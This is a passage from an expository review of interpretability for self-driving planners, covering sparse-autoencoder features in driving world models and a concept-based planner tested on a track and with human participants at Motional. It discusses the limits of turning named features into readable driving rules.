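Some newer systems, called driving world models, also predict how the scene will develop and use the same internal activity to choose actions. Tao, Liu and colleagues examined three of them in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (November 2026). Besides ordinary sparse autoencoders, they tested dictionaries whose units are blocks of up to four directions, since representing something like a car may take more than one direction. Their own version also lets a block contribute to neighbouring parts of the image, which suits large continuous objects such as roads.

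The researchers checked what the units represented using 300 camera images with machine-generated labels for objects and their relations. For each concept, they chose the best-matching unit and compared the image area where it was active with the labelled area. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. The new method averaged 0.35 over cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. Roads, which cover a large part of most images, scored 0.67, so the other three averaged about 0.24. A rule with the condition "traffic light ahead" would be poorly supported if the unit used for that condition matched traffic lights this poorly.

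Again, the autoencoder that reconstructed the activations best was not the easiest to interpret. One type preserved slightly less of the activations than the standard type (66.8% against 68.0%) but agreed better with the labels across all eleven tasks, with a score of 0.57 against 0.54. A developer who reported only the reconstruction figure would therefore omit the agreement with the labels, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

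Tao and colleagues also prevented two simulated collisions by changing individual blocks. In one scene, they strengthened a direction in a block that responded to the rear of cars, and the vehicle slowed before reaching a truck. In the other, they removed a block associated with roads, and the vehicle slowed and changed its path. They found both cases by searching through scenes they had already used to fit their method. The changes were also large, about 10 times and 2.5 times the size of the original activity. The results show that the blocks can affect driving, but a planner under such a large disturbance may behave quite differently from one in ordinary use.

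### Concepts on the dashboard of a real car

The most realistic test of named concepts took place in a car. Researchers from MIT and Motional, which develops driverless taxis, described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, September 2026). The planner they used receives a list of objects from a separate perception system, so the study tests whether named concepts help people, but not whether anyone can find concepts in a network that works from images.

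The original planner compares 146 candidate trajectories and scores each by how closely it resembles human driving. Kenny and colleagues replaced the planner's last layer with two small networks. The first outputs values for eight or ten concepts, such as "close to another vehicle" and "approaching stopped vehicle", and the second scores the trajectory from these values alone. They trained both networks to match labelled examples of the concepts and to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. In simulation, the modified planner's results differed from the original's by less than 1%. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because every score depends on the concept values.

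That guarantee covers the concept values but not the accuracy of their labels. On new data, average precision was 23% and average recall 77%, so the planner usually detected a concept that was present but also reported it in many scenes where it was absent. For cyclists, F1 was close to zero. Since the planner still drove as well as before, the concept values probably carry information that has little to do with their labels. A value called "intersection", for instance, might also reflect how much free space is ahead. For one of the three events on the test track, the researchers used a different design, in which the concept values did not affect the driving.

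A safety driver sat at the wheel during the track tests and could see the concept values on a display. The team did not plan the three surprising events in advance:

| Event | Driver's first explanation | Concept display | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stops before a pick-up zone | The zone | High value for "close to another vehicle" | Car drives on once the driver has moved it away from parked cars |
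| Car stops beside a traffic cone | The cone | "Approaching stopped vehicle" rises just before the stop | Car stops in the same place without the cone |
| Car stops for a cyclist | The planner detected the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stays below 1% | The planner received no data about cyclists, and a backup system braked |

The cyclist case is a real counterpart to the invented detector that relied on white stripes. The car stopped safely each time, so it would have passed a behavioural test, but its planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, a driver who knew this could slow down or take over sooner, and engineers could correct the fault. The display aroused suspicion, but a low value alone was weak evidence because the cyclist concept was unreliable everywhere. The researchers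 later found the cause by analysing the system, but a reviewer could also have found it by reading a list of the planner's inputs.

Tomov (2026), one of the study's senior researchers, explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the team used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps", so these faults are not evidence about Motional's current taxis. Tomov also writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist case is an exception, because a backup system outside the planner braked the car, and no concept was involved.

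The team then tested whether the display helped other people. Nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three events. They chose an explanation for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something in the scene were different, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same recordings with the concept values and answered again. Understanding improved for eight of the nine Motional participants and 27 of the 30 members of the public. These figures include people who only became more confident in a correct answer. Participants whose understanding improved tended to make better predictions. The study had no control group, so watching the clips a second time may explain part of the gain.

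A second study, with 100 participants, used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person drove while the planner ran in the background. One group saw the concept values and the other saw data about the car's motion. In surprising situations, the group that saw concept values did better on all three kinds of question, by 1.29 standard deviations for what the planner was taking in, 1.00 for why it acted as it did, and 0.61 for what it would do if something changed. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the last figure means that about 73% of people with the concept display predicted better than the average person without it. The 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 0.20 to 1.01, so the true effect could be small. In unsurprising situations, the concept display made no significant difference.

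This is good evidence that named concepts can help a person anticipate what a particular car will do in a particular situation. A reviewer, however, has to judge the whole operational design domain and find faults that no display indicates. The participants watched short clips that the researchers had chosen to match concepts on the display, and nobody had to look for an unknown fault, assess a safety argument or decide whether to approve a vehicle. The nine experts also worked for the manufacturer, so the study had no independent assessors. One experiment could test whether concepts help reviewers by giving two groups of assessors the same test results, adding concept values for one group, and counting how many planted faults each group finds.

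### From named features to rules

Named features fall far short of a set of rules. The rule "if a car ahead is standing still and the light is red, stop" has conditions, a way of combining them and a conclusion. The three studies of camera-driven networks provide candidates for the conditions and estimates of their influence on the output. They do not establish how strong the "car ahead" feature has to be before the planner stops, or what the planner does when that feature favours stopping and the one for a green light favours driving on.

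Engineers could try to fill this gap by fitting a decision tree to the feature strengths, much as ECLAIRE fits rules to activations, but none of the three teams did so. The rules might become too long to read easily. The autoencoder in GTRS can use 64 features to describe a single trajectory, and several of them may represent a car ahead. Even the 24 active features in the single-camera planner far exceed the five conditions per rule that one earlier method allowed to keep its rules readable.

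Errors would also add up. The tree may not match the features, the features may not fully reproduce the activations, and a feature's name may not fit everything that activates it. If each step were right for 95% of decisions and the errors were independent, the finished rules would be right for about 86%. The 95% is an invented figure, and it is generous for the names, because even the best units in the driving world models matched cars and traffic lights poorly.

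Motional's modified planner comes closest to letting engineers extract short rules, because a small network makes the final choice from eight or ten named values. The same method could in principle work on a camera-driven model, and Kenny and colleagues expect it to. Somebody would first have to label a large set of scenes with every concept that matters, and the planner would have to recognise those concepts much more reliably than it recognised cyclists. Until then, named features are more useful to a reviewer for choosing tests, such as a red light with no car in front, than for describing how the network drives.
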